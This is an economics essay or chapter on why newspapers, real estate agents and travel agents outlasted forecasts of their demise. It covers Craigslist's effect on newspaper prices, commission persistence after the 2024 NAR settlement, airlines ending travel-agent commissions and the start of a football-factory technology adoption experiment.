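A publisher can keep printing longer by charging more. If each subscriber on the invented route brought in $3 instead of $1.50, the route would need only 20 subscribers and would last 20 years, as long as the higher price did not make people cancel faster. A publisher can also print on fewer days. In 2008 Meyer expected many papers to print only once or twice a week, and within days the Christian Science Monitor announced such a plan, according to Schweizer Journalist (2008). By 2025 more than 80 percent of American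 dailies printed fewer than seven days a week, and roughly a quarter printed fewer than four, according to the Local News Initiative's *The State of Local News 2025* (2025).

Meyer also admitted that he had underestimated how fast the internet would affect newspapers. Daily circulation fell from between 50 and 60 million at the turn of the century to just over 15 million, according to Fortune (2025). A straight line through those figures reaches zero between 2033 and 2036, about a decade before Meyer's line, although his line tracks readership rather than circulation.

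If circulation instead falls by a constant percentage each year, it never reaches zero. The fifty large papers in *US newspaper circulations 2026* (Brooker, 2026) printed 1.99 million copies a day in the six months to March 2026, and their circulation had fallen by an average of 15 percent in a year. At that rate it would halve about every four years, leaving roughly 390,000 copies a day after ten years. Neither calculation shows when a publisher should stop printing, because that depends on the costs and on what the remaining readers will pay.

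In 2008, 41 of 43 press experts interviewed for a German foundation saw no lethal danger to the printed newspaper for the next 20 to 30 years. They may have been too optimistic or may yet prove right, since the period they forecast runs until at least 2028.

### Fewer papers and much less advertising

The table's figures for papers, copies and jobs come from the Local News Initiative. The revenue figure for 2000 comes from Djourelova and colleagues, and the one for 2022 is a Pew Research Center estimate.

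| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers, daily and weekly | Nearly 9,000 (2004) | About 5,400 (2026) |
| Copies, daily and weekly papers combined | About 120 million (2005) | About 38 million (2025) |
| Newspaper jobs | 365,460 (2005) | 91,550 (2024) |
| Advertising revenue | $49 billion (2000) | $9.8 billion (2022) |
| Revenue from readers | $11 billion (2000) | $11.6 billion (2022) |

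The pessimists were largely right about revenue. Advertising income fell by 80 percent, or nearly 90 percent after adjusting for inflation. Newspapers' total income from advertisers and readers fell from $60 billion to about $21 billion. Most of the decline came too late to fit Crichton's prediction, but advertising revenue had already fallen to $26 billion by 2010.

Newspaper closures have sped up recently. The Local News Initiative counted 170 between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week. Thirty were small or medium-size papers in Illinois. Across the country, 238 counties now have no local source of news. Analysts expected newspaper revenue to fall about 5 percent in 2026. Dick Tofel, a consultant who co-founded the investigative outlet ProPublica, expects a "continued, slow bleed," with an enormous number of failures if there is a recession.

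Some newspapers now publish only online. The Star-Ledger, New Jersey's largest newspaper, stopped printing in February 2025 and became a statewide website. That August the Atlanta Journal-Constitution announced that it would stop printing at the end of the year.

The New York Times is the great success among the incumbents. It added 420,000 digital subscribers in the third quarter of 2026 and had 13.76 million subscribers in all (Owen, *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers*, 2026). Digital subscriptions brought in $421.3 million (久遠, Media Innovation, 2026), about 55 percent of its total revenue of $768.5 million (Press.pl, 2026). The paper prints only 222,700 copies a day on average, a distant second to the Wall Street Journal's 391,200. The company has outlived the forecasts, but it has moved from selling advertising to selling subscriptions.

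Few other newspapers can copy this. Fewer than one in five Americans pay for news, and local papers are losing readers online too. Monthly page views at the 100 largest newspapers that the Local News Initiative could measure fell by more than 45 percent in four years. AI summaries in search results may explain part of the drop, since readers no longer need to click through to the articles. Katz (2026) reports in *New York Times Faces AI Questions as Digital Subscriber Growth Shines* that the Times's chief executive has also had to address the risk AI poses to the paper's business.

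### How Craigslist changed newspaper prices

Craigslist, a website of mostly free classified ads, started in the San Francisco area in 1995. It opened in nine more American cities in 2000, in four more in each of the next two years, and in hundreds of other places by 2008. Seamans and Zhu (2010), in *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets*, used this gradual spread to measure Craigslist's effect on newspapers. Sites such as eBay and Monster served the whole country from the start, so researchers had no places without them for comparison.

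A newspaper sells to readers, to classified advertisers and to display advertisers, who buy the larger ads printed beside the articles. Seamans and Zhu begin with a simple model of how these prices depend on one another. Write S for the number of potential readers and p for the subscription price, on a scale where the keenest reader would pay 1. The number of subscribers is then

D = S(1 - p)

Advertisers pay according to the number of subscribers. Write m and n for the sizes of the classified and display markets, in units that fit the same scale. The most profitable ad rate turns out to be D/2, at which half of the potential advertisers buy. Each subscriber therefore brings in (m + n)/4 from advertising. Without any advertising, the best subscription price would be 1/2. With it, the newspaper gains by passing half of the advertising income per subscriber back to readers as a discount:

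p = 1/2 - (m + n)/8

The table shows figures for an invented newspaper with m = 1 and n = 1.5, so classified ads make up 40 percent of its advertising, as they did nationally in 2000. The model ignores printing costs.

| | Before Craigslist | Half of classified advertisers leave | All of them leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription price | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Potential readers who subscribe | 81% | 75% | 69% |
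| Display ad rate (before = 100) | 100 | 92 | 85 |
| Total revenue (before = 100) | 100 | 85 | 72 |
| Share of revenue that readers pay | 23% | 33% | 45% |

When Craigslist enters a newspaper's market, the newspaper raises its subscription price. It had kept the price low to attract readers for advertisers, and with fewer advertisers, each reader is worth less to it. Some readers then leave, so display advertisers pay less too, even though Craigslist carries no display ads. Nationally, newspapers shifted even further toward relying on readers, who supplied 18 percent of their income in 2000 and about 54 percent in 2022, partly because display advertisers also had new places to advertise.

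Seamans and Zhu tested the model with prices and circulation for nearly all American newspapers, taken from industry yearbooks published between 1999 and 2008, and with classified rates from an advertising directory. They treated a newspaper as dependent on classified ads if it had a classified-ad manager. They then compared changes at these newspapers after Craigslist entered their county with changes at other newspapers. This is a *difference-in-differences* design, like the comparison of cities before and after Uber. The results would be misleading if Craigslist had picked places where newspapers were already weakening. That seems unlikely, because the site chose cities based on users' requests and made little effort to maximize its profit.

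Seamans's *New Research Looks at Craigslist's Damaging Blow to Local Newspapers* gives the final estimates for newspapers that relied on classified ads. Craigslist's arrival cut their classified rates by 20.7 percent, circulation by 4.4 percent and display rates by 3.1 percent, and raised their subscription prices by 3.3 percent. All four changes match the model. The classified estimate is less certain than it looks, because its margin of error in the 2010 version was about as large as the estimate itself.

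Craigslist was only one of the things that destroyed newspapers' old business model. *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets* estimates that Craigslist saved buyers of classified ads $5.0 billion between 2000 and 2007, or a little over $600 million a year. Newspapers had sold nearly $20 billion of classified ads in 2000. Buyers' savings are not the same as publishers' losses, but the gap is large enough to suggest that national job, car and auction sites, search advertising and two recessions caused much of the remaining damage. The study deliberately excludes these factors.

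Djourelova and colleagues repeated the comparison with staff lists from more than 1,500 daily newspapers between 1995 and 2010. Newspapers that relied on classified ads cut their staff by 14 percent after Craigslist arrived, and editors who covered politics lost their jobs disproportionately. Mentions of local members of Congress and candidates fell by about 30 percent. Craigslist had no significant effect on the number of newspapers, so a count of surviving titles would not reflect these losses.

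The studies agree that circulation fell but disagree about why. Seamans and Zhu found that subscription prices rose, but the size of the rise varied between versions of their model, and Djourelova and colleagues found no significant rise. They also found that the people who stopped reading were those likely to be interested in news, whereas interest in classified ads made no difference, and concluded that readers were reacting to thinner coverage. Higher prices and worse newspapers could both have driven readers away, but the evidence for the price rise is weaker.

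### Loyal readers and higher prices

When cheap alternatives take an incumbent's casual customers, those who stay are often the ones who care least about price. The incumbent can then earn more by charging them a high price than by cutting its price to win the others back. Economists and managers have seen the same pattern in other shrinking industries.

Suppose a newspaper has 600 casual subscribers who would pay up to $200 a year and 400 loyal subscribers who would pay up to $450. The best single price is $200, which brings in $200,000, because a price of $450 would bring in only $180,000. Then free news websites reduce what casual readers would pay to $100. Cutting the price to $100 would keep everyone but bring in only $100,000, so the newspaper raises its price to $450. It loses 60 percent of its subscribers but only 10 percent of its subscription income, and it prints fewer copies.

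The national figures fit this pattern. Readers paid newspapers slightly more in total in 2022 than in 2000, without adjusting for inflation, while circulation fell by about two-thirds. Some of the later money came from digital subscriptions, but print prices also rose steeply. In New York, a weekday copy of the Times cost $1 at a newsstand in early 2007 and $2.50 in 2012. Readers who still buy print would have to give up familiar habits to switch. They know where everything is in the paper, and many have read it at breakfast for decades, a routine that a website does not replace.

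Loyal readers are also getting older. In 2002 Cole said that when a printed newspaper reader died, no new reader took their place. Of the fifty large papers that Brooker examined, only the Villages Daily Sun sold more printed copies in the six months to March 2026 than a year earlier. It serves The Villages, a huge retirement community in Florida. Raising prices lets most publishers keep earning from a shrinking readership for some years, but it does not bring in younger readers.

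Printed ads have helped too, because advertisers pay much more to reach a print reader than an online one. A page has room for only a few ads, whereas online an advertiser can reach the same person through thousands of other websites. In a Medill poll of news consumers in the Chicago area, 5 percent said they got their news from a printed newspaper all the time, against 40 percent who used a smartphone. Yet print brought in about half of American newspapers' advertising revenue in 2022. Publishers therefore find it hard to give up the income from print even when most readers have moved to the website.

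### Laws that support print

State laws require governments to publish notices of hearings, budgets and contracts in a newspaper, and often require the same of lenders who foreclose on a home and people who settle an estate. The newspaper charges for each notice, and an official who would rather post it free on the county's website may not have that choice. This income probably matters most to small weeklies with few other advertisers. Where the law requires a printed paper, the income also gives them a reason to keep printing.

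Publishers defend the rule that governments must print public notices in newspapers by arguing that officials should not control the only record of their own notices. A printed page also reaches people without internet access, and nobody can quietly change it later. Critics reply that few people now read the notices in print and that taxpayers are subsidizing newspapers. This protection for newspapers depends on legislatures, some of which have begun to loosen it. A 2022 Florida law allows local governments to publish notices on a county website instead.

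Federal law also let some rival American newspapers act as a cartel. From the 1930s on, competing papers in some cities entered *joint operating agreements*, under which they kept separate newsrooms but shared printing, sold advertising together and pooled profits. In 1969 the Supreme Court ruled that the agreement between two papers in Tucson, Arizona, broke antitrust law. Congress responded with the Newspaper Preservation Act of 1970, which exempted existing agreements and allowed new ones if one of the papers was failing and the attorney general approved. Rivals in the same city could then set advertising and subscription prices together, even though bar associations lost the power to set legal fees a few years later.

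The antitrust exemption for joint operating agreements kept second newspapers alive in cities that would probably have supported only one. It limited competition between the two papers but didn't stop classified ads from moving to the internet. In 2009, after advertising collapsed in the recession, Denver, Seattle and Tucson each lost one of the two printed papers in their agreements. The Arizona Daily Star, which survived in Tucson, now prints about 13,900 copies a day.

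## Real estate agents and travel agents after online listings and booking

Real estate agents and travel agents seemed as vulnerable to the internet as newspapers, because agents sold access to information that customers could not easily find themselves. A home buyer needed an agent to learn which homes were for sale, and a traveler needed one to compare flights and fares. From the mid-1990s on, people could look up homes, flights and fares online.

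American real estate agents kept their business model. They still earn a percentage of the price of almost every home sold, and their trade group, the National Association of Realtors, has roughly twice as many members as in the mid-1990s. Travel agents lost the commissions that airlines used to pay them, and the number of travel agent jobs fell by about 40 percent between 2000 and 2014.

### One forecast for two trades

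In *The Road Ahead* (1995), Bill Gates, then the head of Microsoft, predicted that computer networks would become the "universal middleman" and that many sales would involve only the buyer and the seller. Microsoft acted on the idea in both trades, launching the travel site Expedia in 1996 and a home-buying site, HomeAdvisor, in 1998. In 1997 two professors of real estate, John Baen and Randall Guttery, published the article *The Coming Downsizing of Real Estate*.

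Mark Ridinger of the Potomac Institute, a policy research organization near Washington, later wrote that travel agents were close to extinction while real estate agents were thriving, although investors and commentators had widely expected the web to eliminate them. Only 9 percent of American homes sold without a broker in 2012, down from 13 percent in 2008.

Rich Barton founded Expedia inside Microsoft and then co-founded Zillow, a home listings website that opened in 2006. Expedia competes with travel agents by selling tickets and hotel rooms, while Zillow earned its money largely by selling advertising to real estate agents. Redfin set out to do away with brokers and their commissions but became a brokerage.

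Forecasts of a collapse returned in 2024, when NAR agreed to change its commission rules. Some studies suggested that the pay of buyers' agents could fall by half, and the Los Angeles broker Jason Oppenheim spoke of "armageddon," according to The Real Deal's *Much ado about nothing*. More recently, Han (2026) reports in *AI-enabled consumers could challenge real estate commission norms* that the consulting firm Alloy Advisors expects AI to push commission rates down. The firm estimates that commissions on a $400,000 home now come to $23,000, or 5.75 percent.

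### The listing service and the shared commission

Home sellers in the United States usually sign a contract with a *listing agent*, promising a commission of 5 or 6 percent of the price if the home sells. The listing agent enters the home in a *multiple listing service* (MLS), a database that local agents share. Other agents search it for homes that suit their clients, and the one who brings the buyer gets part of the commission, usually half.

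Until 2024, NAR required listing agents to state in the MLS what they would pay the buyer's agent. The offer was visible to agents but not to buyers. The seller paid both agents from the sale proceeds, so buyers often believed their own agent cost them nothing.

The custom of standard, shared commissions is older than the databases. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (Barwick, Pathak and Wong, 2017) traces it to the trade's first code of ethics, adopted in 1913, which told agents to charge the commission their local board prescribed and to split it equally with any member who produced a buyer. In Boston the usual rate was 2.5 percent in the 1920s. The city's real estate exchange listed 5 percent in 1940, and that has been the most common rate there ever since. The Supreme Court ruled in 1950 that the Washington, D.C., board had broken antitrust law by fixing its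 members' commissions. Boards then had to stop prescribing rates, but agents kept charging the customary ones.

On a $500,000 home with a 5 percent commission, the seller pays $25,000. The buyer's and seller's brokerages, the firms their agents work for, each receive $12,500. The agent typically keeps 60 percent of that, or $7,500, and the firm keeps $5,000.

Online listings do not seem to have reduced real estate commission rates much. In the Federal Reserve study *Commissions and Omissions*, Banerjee and Paciorek (2025) examined the rates offered to buyers' agents in more than 45 million listings between 1995 and 2023. The average fell from about 3 percent in the late 1990s to about 2.7 percent. Rates clustered tightly at 3 percent in 2002 and were more spread out by 2022, though 3 percent was still the most common. Inflation-adjusted house prices nearly doubled over the same period, so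 the buyer's agent's commission on a typical home rose by about 80 percent in real terms.

Controlling for house prices removes the downward trend in commission rates. Each 1 percent rise in prices was associated with a rate about 0.003 percentage points lower, enough for rising prices to account for more than half of the national decline. Agents may accept a lower percentage when each sale is worth more. Websites may still have had an effect, but they reached the whole country at once, which makes their effect hard to separate from other national trends.

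### How agents punish discounts

A cheap brokerage needs its competitors to bring buyers, so it cannot win customers the way a cheap shop can. Suppose a buyer's agent can show a client two similar $400,000 homes, one offering the agent's firm a 2.5 percent commission and the other 2 percent. The first pays the firm $2,000 more, of which the agent keeps about $1,200. Favoring the better-paying home is called *steering*, and the client may never learn that it happened.

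Barwick and colleagues measured the effect of the commission offered to the buyer's agent, using 653,475 listings from eastern Massachusetts between 1998 and 2011. About 59 percent of the listings offered 2.5 percent, and another 31 percent offered 2 percent. Homes that offered less than 2.5 percent were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer to sell, but their sale prices differed little.

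The researchers tried to rule out other reasons that low-commission homes might sell badly. They compared the same home at different times, in case such homes were less attractive. They used property deeds to compare different sales by the same owner, in case more patient sellers chose cheaper agents. They also compared pairs of homes that one agent had listed in the same year for nearly the same fee, but with different commission offers to the buyer's agent. The listing agent had the same reason to work hard on both homes, but the one with the lower offer was still less likely to sell.

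The brokerages that handled the most purchases represented the buyers of a disproportionately small share of low-commission homes. If their reluctance left those homes with fewer potential buyers, it would explain about 40 percent of the gap in sales. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle*, an earlier version of the study, Barwick, Pathak and Wong also found that new brokerages that charged low commissions grew more slowly than comparable newcomers that charged more.

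These penalties can outweigh what a seller saves by offering a lower commission. Suppose a $400,000 home would normally have a 70 percent chance of selling, after 100 days on the market, and each extra day costs the owner $80 in interest, taxes and upkeep. Offering a 2 percent commission instead of 2.5 percent saves $2,000 if the home sells. The chance of a sale falls to 66.5 percent, so the expected saving is $1,330, and 12 more days on the market cost $960. The owner comes out $370 ahead, but the risk of not selling rises by 3.5 percentage points. If a failed sale would cost more than about $10,600, perhaps because the owner has already bought another home, the lower commission loses money on average.

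The penalty for offering a low commission depends on what other sellers offer. Low-commission homes did worse in neighborhoods where more of the other listings offered a high commission. If every seller in a town offered 2 percent, agents would have no higher-commission homes to steer their clients toward, but no single seller can make the others do this.

### Agents' incentives and their number

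Percentage commissions also give listing agents little reason to hold out for a better price. The economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson studied about 98,000 home sales in suburban Chicago, including roughly 3,300 of homes owned by real estate agents, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?* After controlling for location, characteristics and condition, they found that agents' own homes stayed on the market almost ten days longer than other homes and sold for about 3.7 percent more.

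On a $300,000 home, the 3.7 percent premium that agents get when selling their own homes is $11,100. An owner who pays a 6 percent commission would keep about $10,430 of that. The listing agent, who ends up with 1.5 percent of the price, would earn only $167 more for ten more days of work, and so has a financial reason to advise the client to accept the first decent offer. The premium might also exist because agents own better homes than the data show or are more patient sellers. But it was larger where agents had a bigger information advantage over their clients, which fits the principal-agent explanation better. As with legal work, the client cannot easily see how hard the agent tried.

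Uniform commissions do not make most agents rich, because it is easy to become one. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Enrico Moretti (2003) asked what happens when the commission rate is fixed and anyone can enter the trade. Write c for the commission rate, P for the average price of a home, H for the number of homes sold in a year and w for the income that makes the job worth doing. New agents keep arriving until each earns only w, so the number of agents is

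n = c × P × H / w

Suppose a city sells 10,000 homes a year at $200,000 each, the commission rate is 6 percent, and agents enter the business until each earns $60,000 a year. Commissions total $120 million, enough for 2,000 agents. Each sale has a buyer's side and a seller's side, so an agent handles ten sides a year. If home prices double, commissions will support 4,000 agents who handle five sides each and earn no more than before. Sellers will pay an extra $120 million a year, which will support 2,000 more agents to do the same total amount of work.

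Hsieh and Moretti studied real estate agents in 282 metropolitan areas using the American censuses of 1980 and 1990. In cities where land became more expensive, a larger share of workers became agents, each sold fewer homes per hour worked, and their real wages did not change. In 1990 homes in Boston cost roughly twice as much as in Minneapolis, and the typical Boston agent sold about half as many. The researchers could not completely rule out that clients in expensive cities got better service, but buyers there spent only slightly longer searching, so the extra agents probably did not help them much.

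Real estate has no equivalent of the taxi medallion to limit the number of agents, so newcomers absorb the excess earnings. Easy entry and fixed commission rates also give inexperienced agents a large share of the market, especially after housing booms (Gilbukh and Goldsmith-Pinkham 2020). A fall in commissions would therefore threaten agents' jobs more than their individual incomes. In the invented city, halving the rate after prices doubled would leave work for only 2,000 of the 4,000 agents.

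### The 2024 settlement

Home sellers in Missouri sued NAR and several large brokerages in 2019, arguing that the rule on offers to buyers' agents kept commissions high. A jury agreed in October 2023 and awarded $1.8 billion in damages. In March 2024 NAR settled for $418 million and promised new rules, which took effect on August 17, 2024. Listing agents may no longer advertise a buyer's agent's commission in the MLS, and sellers no longer have to offer one. Buyers must sign an agreement stating their agent's pay before touring a home. A federal appeals court upheld the settlement in August 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Appeals Court Affirms NAR Settlement, Effectively Ending Commission Lawsuit Saga*).

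The settlement is a good test of whether the formal rule was holding prices up. The table shows Redfin's figures for the average buyer's agent commission on completed sales.

| Quarter | What happened | Average commission |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Before the verdict | 2.51% |
| Early 2024 | NAR announced the settlement | 2.43% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | New rules took effect | 2.36% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | | 2.43% |
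| Third quarter of 2025 | | 2.42% |

The dip of 0.07 percentage points amounts to $280 on a $400,000 home, and the rate recovered within a year. It rose most on cheaper homes. Buyers' agents earned 2.52 percent on homes under $500,000 in the third quarter of 2025, up from 2.45 percent a year earlier, while the rate on homes above $1 million fell slightly.

RISMedia, a trade publisher, at first recorded a larger drop, with total commissions for both agents falling from 5.64 to 4.96 percent in the months after the rules changed, according to Axios' *Why broker fees have barely changed since the big settlement*. In RISMedia's next annual study, the dip was within the range of past fluctuations.

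The 2026 evidence points the same way, though it comes from surveys, which are less reliable than sale records. Inman, a real estate news site, found that about two-thirds of 213 agents questioned in February and March reported no significant change in commissions since the settlement. *Two Years After the Commission Shakeup, Real Estate Fees Went Up* (Acosta, 2026) cites a February survey of 533 agents by the referral company Clever, which put the total commission at about 5.70 percent, with 2.82 percent for the buyer's agent. That is higher than Redfin's average, perhaps because agents tend to report the rate they ask for. In December, Ostrowski (2026), in *A landmark lawsuit was supposed to help homebuyers save money*, was still asking why the savings had not come.

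*More Unrepresented Buyers, More Experienced Agents* (Burdick, 2025) reports that Jefferson Duarte and David Zhang found slightly more buyers now go without an agent, an increase of about 1.7 percent. Agents with at least five years' experience gained 2.1 percent in market share among sellers and 1.2 percent among buyers, while discount brokerages gained almost nothing. Hsieh and Moretti's argument would predict the shift toward experienced agents if clients became choosier, although a slow housing market may also have driven out beginners.

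Evidence from state laws had already suggested that requiring written agreements would not lower commission rates. Fifteen states had required them before the settlement, some since the 1990s. Banerjee and Paciorek estimated that these laws lowered commissions by 0.03 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. They also found no clear effect from state laws that forbid agents to refund part of their commission to buyers.

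Gi Heung Kim, an economist at Boston College, estimated that commissions would fall by at least half if buyers and sellers each paid their own agents and the market set the fees. RISMedia (2025) calls this arrangement full decoupling. The settlement made a smaller change, because sellers may still pay the buyer's agent, and most do.

### Why the rate held

Many home sellers never ask for a lower commission. *Only 1 in 3 sellers are negotiating agent commissions* (Dickerson, 2026) reports a July 2026 survey by Clever of 500 recent sellers, of whom 65 percent had interviewed only one agent and 59 percent did not know they could decline to pay the buyer's agent. Only a third of those who used an agent asked for a lower rate. Of those who asked, 93 percent got one, and nine in ten of the reductions were worth at least half a percentage point, or $2,000 on a $400,000 home. Among sellers who got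 a discount, 39 percent said it was because their home was likely to sell easily. Even so, many sellers miss a large saving because they don't ask.

Agents quote nearly the same price even to people who ask, which habit does not explain. In 2025 the Consumer Policy Center, an advocacy group, had two researchers phone agents in 26 cities and pose as buyers. *Seller Negotiations and 3% Risk Premiums* (Larsen, 2025) reports that 95 percent of the 269 agents who answered a question about their rate quoted between 2.5 and 3 percent, and that agents with two sales charged as much as agents with forty. Agents refused to bargain with the supposed buyers, often saying that the seller would pay anyway, yet 171 of 254 said they would accept less from a determined seller. One brokerage chief objected that the study was looking for bad behavior and should also have interviewed real buyers.

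Economists call it *tacit collusion* when competitors keep prices up without an agreement, because each expects the others to do the same and to punish anyone who doesn't. A housing counselor in Oregon described something close to this in Cornelissen, McCann and Weiland (2026), *Escalating Housing Costs, Hidden Listings*, saying that nobody fights about the 3 percent commission and that a buyer known for bargaining would have trouble finding an agent. Listing agents have found other ways to tell buyers' agents what they will pay. Most phone or text, but a few have left three cookies on the kitchen counter during a showing to signal 3 percent.

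Sellers also have reason to fear offering buyers' agents nothing. Buyers can now see nearly every home online, so their agents cannot hide a low-commission listing as easily as they could in the years that Barwick and colleagues studied. But the written agreement makes buyers responsible for their agent's fee if the seller will not pay it, so buyers now have their own reason to avoid such homes. At 2.4 percent, the fee on a $400,000 home is $9,600 in cash, since mortgage lenders generally do not add it to the loan. If the seller pays the agent and raises the price by the same amount, the buyer can borrow most of the money instead. Repaying $9,600 over 30 years at 6.5 percent interest costs about $61 a month, which is much easier for a buyer who has struggled to save a down payment.

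Sources disagree about how often sellers still pay the buyer's agent. Inman reports that sellers have become more likely to pay since the settlement, but 53 percent of the 223 housing counselors surveyed by Cornelissen and colleagues said that sellers never, rarely or only sometimes paid. Housing counselors mostly advise first-time buyers, who are often poorer and may be less able to insist that the seller pay. The counselors rarely saw a sale collapse over the fee, and only 7 percent thought commissions had fallen.

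The economist Craig Richardson, whose wife is a Realtor, argues on Econlib that commissions stayed the same because the service is worth the money. Cheaper brokerages exist, and owners can sell their homes themselves, but only 7 percent did so in 2023. This is good evidence that people want an agent but much weaker evidence about the price, because a competitive market would not normally charge the same for a beginner as for an expert. Commissions average about 5.4 percent in the United States and 2.7 percent elsewhere, according to figures cited in *NAR Settlement, House Prices, and Consumer Welfare* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2024). Richardson suggests that English buyers do more of the work themselves, which may explain part of the gap.

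The slow housing market probably helped too. Buyers had the upper hand in 2025, and sellers kept paying buyers' agents to attract them. This may end when demand recovers, according to Real Estate News' *After a year of NAR's new rules, commissions are … up?* (2025). That had not happened by September 2026, when even more sellers were making concessions to buyers (Larsen, *Are the Scales Tipping Toward Buyers?*, 2026). If commissions stay near 2.4 percent through the next sellers' market, the slow market will no longer explain them well.

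Sellers' fear and tacit collusion explain the most, because they account for both the uniform rate and the slow growth of discounters. Habit makes both easier to sustain. Buyers also gain less from lower commissions than they might expect. In the model of Buchak and colleagues, cutting the total fee from 6 to 3 percent raises house prices by about 4 percent, since a home that is cheaper to resell is worth more, so most of the gain goes to existing homeowners. Kim's model predicts lower prices, but it leaves out the value of cheaper resale.

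### How airlines stopped paying travel agents

In the early 1990s, American travel agencies sold most airline tickets. Airlines usually paid them a commission of 10 percent of the fare, and travelers paid nothing extra. Commissions were the airlines' largest cost after labor and fuel.

In February 1995 Delta Air Lines capped its commission at $50 for a domestic round trip, and most of its large competitors did the same within days. Travel agents sued, accusing the airlines of acting together, and the airlines settled. More cuts followed, usually with one airline moving first and the others matching it. The table shows what an agency earned on two domestic round trips under the large airlines' standard terms.

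| From | Standard commission | On a $300 ticket | On an $800 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1995 | 10% | $30 | $80 |
| February 1995 | 10%, at most $50 | $30 | $50 |
| Autumn 1997 | 8%, at most $50 | $24 | $50 |
| Autumn 1999 | 5%, at most $50 | $15 | $40 |
| August 2001 | 5%, at most $20 | $15 | $20 |
| March 2002 | None | $0 | $0 |

Delta again went first in March 2002, ending base commissions, the standard payment to every agency. Large agencies could still negotiate bonuses for sending an airline many passengers.

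Delta first capped travel agents' commissions in 1995, a year before Travelocity and Expedia opened, so the airlines were already strong enough to pay agents less before online booking. The internet allowed them to stop paying commissions altogether. By 2002 the large airlines sold tickets on their own websites, and five of them had launched a joint booking site, Orbitz.

An agency that sold 5,000 tickets a year at $300 earned $150,000 in commissions from them before 1995 and nothing after March 2002. It could replace that income by charging $30 per ticket, but only if no customers left. Many agencies introduced such fees. Travelers who had thought the service was free now saw a price for it, while the airline's website charged no fee.

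The number of accredited agency offices fell from more than 30,000 in the mid-1990s to about 13,000 in the early 2010s. This overstates the decline, because some agents began working from home under another agency's accreditation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 120,000 travel agents in 2000 and about 74,000 in 2014. The loss of commissions contributed to the decline, but so did the 2001 recession and the September 11 attacks. The forecast for travel agents correctly predicted that the trade would shrink and how agents would charge for air tickets, but the trade was not close to extinction in 2014, when it still had about 60 percent of its 2000 jobs.

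The travel agents who stayed in business moved into work that websites do badly or that suppliers still pay for. Some manage business travel for companies, which want someone to enforce their spending rules and rebook stranded employees. Others sell cruises, group tours and expensive trips with many parts. Cruise lines still pay commissions, often well above 10 percent of the fare.

### Why airlines could stop and home sellers could not

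| | Homes | Airline tickets |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the listings | Agents, through the MLS | Airlines |
| Who pays the commission | An owner who sells perhaps once a decade | A company that sells tickets every day |
| Can the supplier sell direct? | Yes, but few owners do | Yes, by phone and then online |
| How often customers buy | A few times in a lifetime | Often every year |
| What a mistake costs | Possibly tens of thousands of dollars | Usually no more than the fare |

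An airline owns its seats and can sell them on any website, but home listings come from thousands of owners, and agents collect them. Zillow needs those listings to attract visitors and needs agents to buy its advertising, so it has had little reason to attack commissions. NAR let brokerages withhold their listings from online competitors until the Justice Department sued and won a settlement in 2008. Some brokerages now market homes privately before entering them in the MLS, or never enter them. Cornelissen and colleagues surveyed counselors, 46 percent of whom said their clients struggled with such listings at least sometimes.

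Who pays the commission matters more: home sellers pay real estate agents, while airlines paid travel agents. A seller who offers less than the going rate acts alone, and agents can take their buyers to other houses. When the large airlines cut commissions within days of one another, travel agents had few other airlines to recommend. Each airline also sold millions of tickets, so it could risk testing whether passengers would still come, whereas most homeowners would be testing a lower commission on a single sale of their largest asset.

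Customers learn to do without an agent faster when they buy often. A traveler who books an awkward connection online loses an afternoon and does better next time, but someone who sells a home alone may not find out for years, if ever, that the price was too low. Ridinger says real estate agents survive because people want someone to hold their hand. But travelers had also relied on agents they knew and trusted, and most stopped using them for ordinary flights once the airlines stopped paying agents, so the wish for help probably depends on the stakes.

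Real estate agents and travel agents differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference mattered most, but exceptions within each trade help. Cruise lines can sell their own cabins online, just as airlines sell seats, yet they keep paying agents. A cruise costs more than most flights, and many customers want advice on ships and cabins, so an agent can still send them to a rival line. Home builders sell houses by the hundred through their own sales offices, yet they usually pay buyers' agents too, because so many buyers arrive with one. A supplier can stop paying agents once customers will buy without them, as airline passengers were willing to do by 2002.

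## An experiment in Pakistani football factories

Law firm associates gain little by finishing early, and real estate agents can steer buyers away from homes that pay a low commission. Principal-agent problems like these may keep an old method in use, but nobody can remove them from a whole trade to test this. Five economists ran a similar test in Sialkot, a Pakistani city whose factories make 30 million footballs (soccer balls) a year. They gave factories a tool that lowered costs, but few used it (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017, *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*). When they then paid two workers per factory to demonstrate the tool to the owner, more factories adopted it.

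### A better way to cut pentagons

A standard football has 20 hexagonal panels and 12 pentagonal ones. To make them, a cutter lays a metal die, like a cookie cutter, on a sheet of artificial leather and brings a hydraulic press down on it. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so cutters waste only about 8 percent of the sheet. Pentagons always leave gaps, and even experienced cutters waste 20 to 24 percent with the usual die, which cuts two pentagons joined along a full edge.

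The economists first paid a consultant $4,125 to find an improvement, but the consultant found none. Then one of them, Eric Verhoogen, saw a YouTube video of a Chinese factory that cut pentagons in a different pattern, and he designed a new die with the architect Annalisa Guzzini. The die staggers the pentagons so that neighbors share half an edge, which is the densest known arrangement. It cuts about 272 pentagons from a sheet instead of about 250.

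At the median factory, the new die cut the material cost of a pentagon by 6.8 percent. Pentagons account for about a third of the cost of the sheets, and the sheets for about 45 percent of the cost of a ball, so the saving on the whole ball is

0.068 × 0.33 × 0.45 ≈ 0.010

or about 1 percent. A basic ball costs $2.11 to make, so the die saves roughly 2 cents. Factories earned a margin of only about 8 percent, which makes even 1 percent worth having. After allowing for extra cutting time, the median factory stood to save $413 a month and could recover the cost of the die and related changes in 43 days.

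### Six adopters in fifteen months

In May 2012 the economists randomly divided 132 factories into three groups. They gave 35 factories the die, a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. Another 18 received $300 in cash, the price of the die, in case a lack of money was the obstacle. The remaining 79 received nothing. The economists expected the first group to adopt the die quickly and planned to study how it spread to the others.

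The researchers counted a factory as an adopter once it had made 1,000 balls with the die. By August 2013, only five of the 35 factories given the die had done so, along with one of the 79 given nothing.

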